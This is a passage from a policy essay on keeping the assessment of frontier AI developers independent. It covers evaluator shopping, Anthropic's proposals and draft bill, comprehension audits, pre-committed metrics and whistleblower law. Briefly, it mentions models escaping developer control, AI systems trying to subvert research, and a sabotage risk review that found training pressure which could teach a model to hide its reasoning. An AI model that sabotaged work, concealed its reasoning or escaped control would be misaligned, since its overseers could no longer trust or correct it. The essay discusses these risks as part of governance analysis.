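Anthropic (2026) called this problem "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals published in June. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund or with public money, and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. These ideas closely resemble the Gujarat reforms, but most are options. The basic requirement is only that a developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company.

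In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but an evaluator could still hope that a lenient report would bring in the next contract, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

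Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Fast research alone would not be grounds for blocking a model, so the bill would do less to slow AI research, but it would also give developers less reason to understate how fast their research is moving.

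In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance. In October, Hashim (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and read like business interests winning out over safety. If self-interest can explain both strict rules and weak ones, it is more useful to look at what the rules would do than at the company's motives.

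In November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Embedded evaluators would counter selective disclosure, because people who work inside a company every day can notice evidence that nobody thought to send them. The speed limits would depend on independent measurement more than any other part of the plan, because they would give companies a much stronger reason to report a low acceleration factor.

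Anthropic had already granted evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. But the commitment is voluntary, so the access lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, but it would also have to specify who appoints them and who can remove them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would use government evaluators instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the Act would place them inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The table compares the arrangements.

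| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | the plant | the plant | the plant or the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | a random draw | a central fund | the regulator |
| METR's 2026 assessment | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's June framework | the developer, or a random draw | possibly a common fund or the state | unsettled |
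| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | unsettled, from a federal register | the developer may | unsettled |
| SAFE AI Act draft | the government | the government | the government |

Government evaluators would depend on the government's goodwill, rather than a company's, to keep their jobs. An administration that wants American AI to look strong, or wants to avoid trouble with the industry, could pressure them more easily than it could pressure a nonprofit. Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies later. Fixed terms and waiting periods before taking industry jobs would reduce these pressures, and letting a nonprofit such as METR publish its own assessment alongside the official one would make interference easier to spot.

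A government office also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished testing it by a deadline. Such a rule rewards a company for overwhelming the office or lobbying to keep it small. The institute also points out that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors.

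### Choosing the measures before the results are known

An independent assessor may still have to rely on whatever figures the company has chosen to collect. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated research, including the share of research spending that goes on computing, how researchers divide their time, which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. They warn that companies will probably publish strong benchmark results voluntarily but may not publish weak ones. A company that sells AI agents might also dislike a finding that people and AI together do much better than AI alone.

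If developers had to commit to such a list before knowing the results, selective disclosure would be harder. Readers could tell from a blank row that a developer had made a measurement and withheld it.

The commitment also has to cover definitions, because a developer that promises to report "productivity" can decide later whether that means lines of code, experiments or its staff's opinions. Developers should name their baseline in advance too.

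A critic or a regulator could choose part of the list, so that a company can't commit only to measures on which it expects to look good. Developers will also need to replace some measures as they become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on all of Anthropic's hacking tests that they could no longer measure improvement. Reporting results on the old and new versions side by side for a while would make it harder to hide a bad result by switching measures.

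Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But combined figures can hide a company that is far ahead of the others. If one developer had an acceleration factor of 3 and four others had 1.2, the average would be 1.56, which would not show that one of the five was far past a threshold of 2.

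### Testing whether researchers understand the work

One proposal avoids the acceleration factor. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want independent auditors to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. They object that a measure such as staff productivity has no obvious threshold for what is too high. A rule that stops work when nobody can explain it is easier to act on.

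The auditors would pick an experiment, a dataset or a change to a training method, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people would between them have to explain every important aspect of the work, including the design, code, process and results, without asking an AI for the answers. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

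If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not be punished, because fear of punishment would encourage them to cram or cheat.

The rarer failures are, the more audits it takes to find one. If a share f of the company's work would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail and 90 if only 5% would.

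Some evidence suggests that understanding is slipping. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning it does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Bodkin and colleagues also studied public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on code with no detectable AI involvement. The drop in comments is only suggestive, because it could also mean the code is cleaner, and leading AI companies may work differently from open-source projects.

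Comprehension audits would leave a developer little to gain from slanting its acceleration factor, since the audit results don't depend on that figure. But they can't replace an estimate of speed, because a company whose researchers understood everything could still be improving its models three times as fast as before. Nobody has tried the audits at a leading developer, and the grades would depend on the auditors' judgement. A second panel could check those grades by grading a recording of the same meeting, which would be closer to Gujarat's re-measurement than any check available for an acceleration factor.

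Bodkin and colleagues recognise that an auditor who relies on the company for money or continued access may not want to fail it. Their strongest remedy is compulsory audits in which the company can't select the auditor. A review board, which could be a regulator, would oversee the auditors and hear appeals. Bodkin and colleagues don't settle who would pay the auditors.

### Trade secrets, cost and assessors who want to find risk

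The most serious objection from companies is that assessors could leak their secrets. Random assignment increases this risk because the same assessor may work at one developer this year and its rival the next. Anthropic's framework would bind evaluators to confidentiality but let them say publicly whether a redaction was appropriate and whether it mattered. For government evaluators, federal law also makes it a crime to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

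An earlier case shows that such a compromise can work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and redacted versions of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions small and justified. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

METR's questions also improved Anthropic's report. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to hide its thoughts. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader of the public version could not have prompted that correction. But METR's approval of small redactions in 2025 is little help to readers of its 2026 assessment,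 from which Anthropic removed most of the important evidence.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. METR's 2026 assessment took about half a person-year of work. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Supporting 20 assessors at $500,000 each would cost such a developer $10 million, or 1% of a $1 billion research budget. Finding 20 qualified people would be harder than paying them, because the developers also want to hire them.

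Companies might also complain that assessors want to find danger, because groups that warn about AI risk attract worried staff and donors. Random assignment doesn't help if all the assessors in the pool share the same bias. Gujarat's accuracy bonus suggests a partial solution. It was based on the average difference between an auditor's readings and the engineers' across pollutants, so random errors could cancel out, but a consistent bias in either direction would show. A regulator could similarly compare an assessor's forecasts of benchmark scores with the scores models later achieve. An assessor whose forecasts were always too high would deserve less trust on questions that nobody can check. The regulator could also appoint two assessors with opposite biases and publish both reports.

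### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee who knows that a figure is wrong can correct it without waiting for an assessor to ask. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of its AI Act.

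These laws are better suited to claims about danger than to claims about the speed of AI progress. An engineer who knows that the acceleration factor is 2.2 rather than 1.9 may not have a safety job, and may struggle to show that the difference endangers anyone. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees outside safety jobs, but they need reason to believe that the company has broken a law, and missing a voluntary threshold is not in itself illegal.

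American securities law gives more help to someone who thinks a company has exaggerated its progress than to someone who thinks it has understated it. The law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The reward gives informants a financial motive to accuse companies, but they receive nothing unless the SEC's case succeeds. An employee who thinks the company has understated its progress to avoid safety measures can't get a comparable reward unless the understatement also misled investors.

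Anthropic's June framework would protect contractors as well as employees, and would ban contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities. The ban would not have covered the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked losing OpenAI shares by refusing to give up the right to criticise the company in public.
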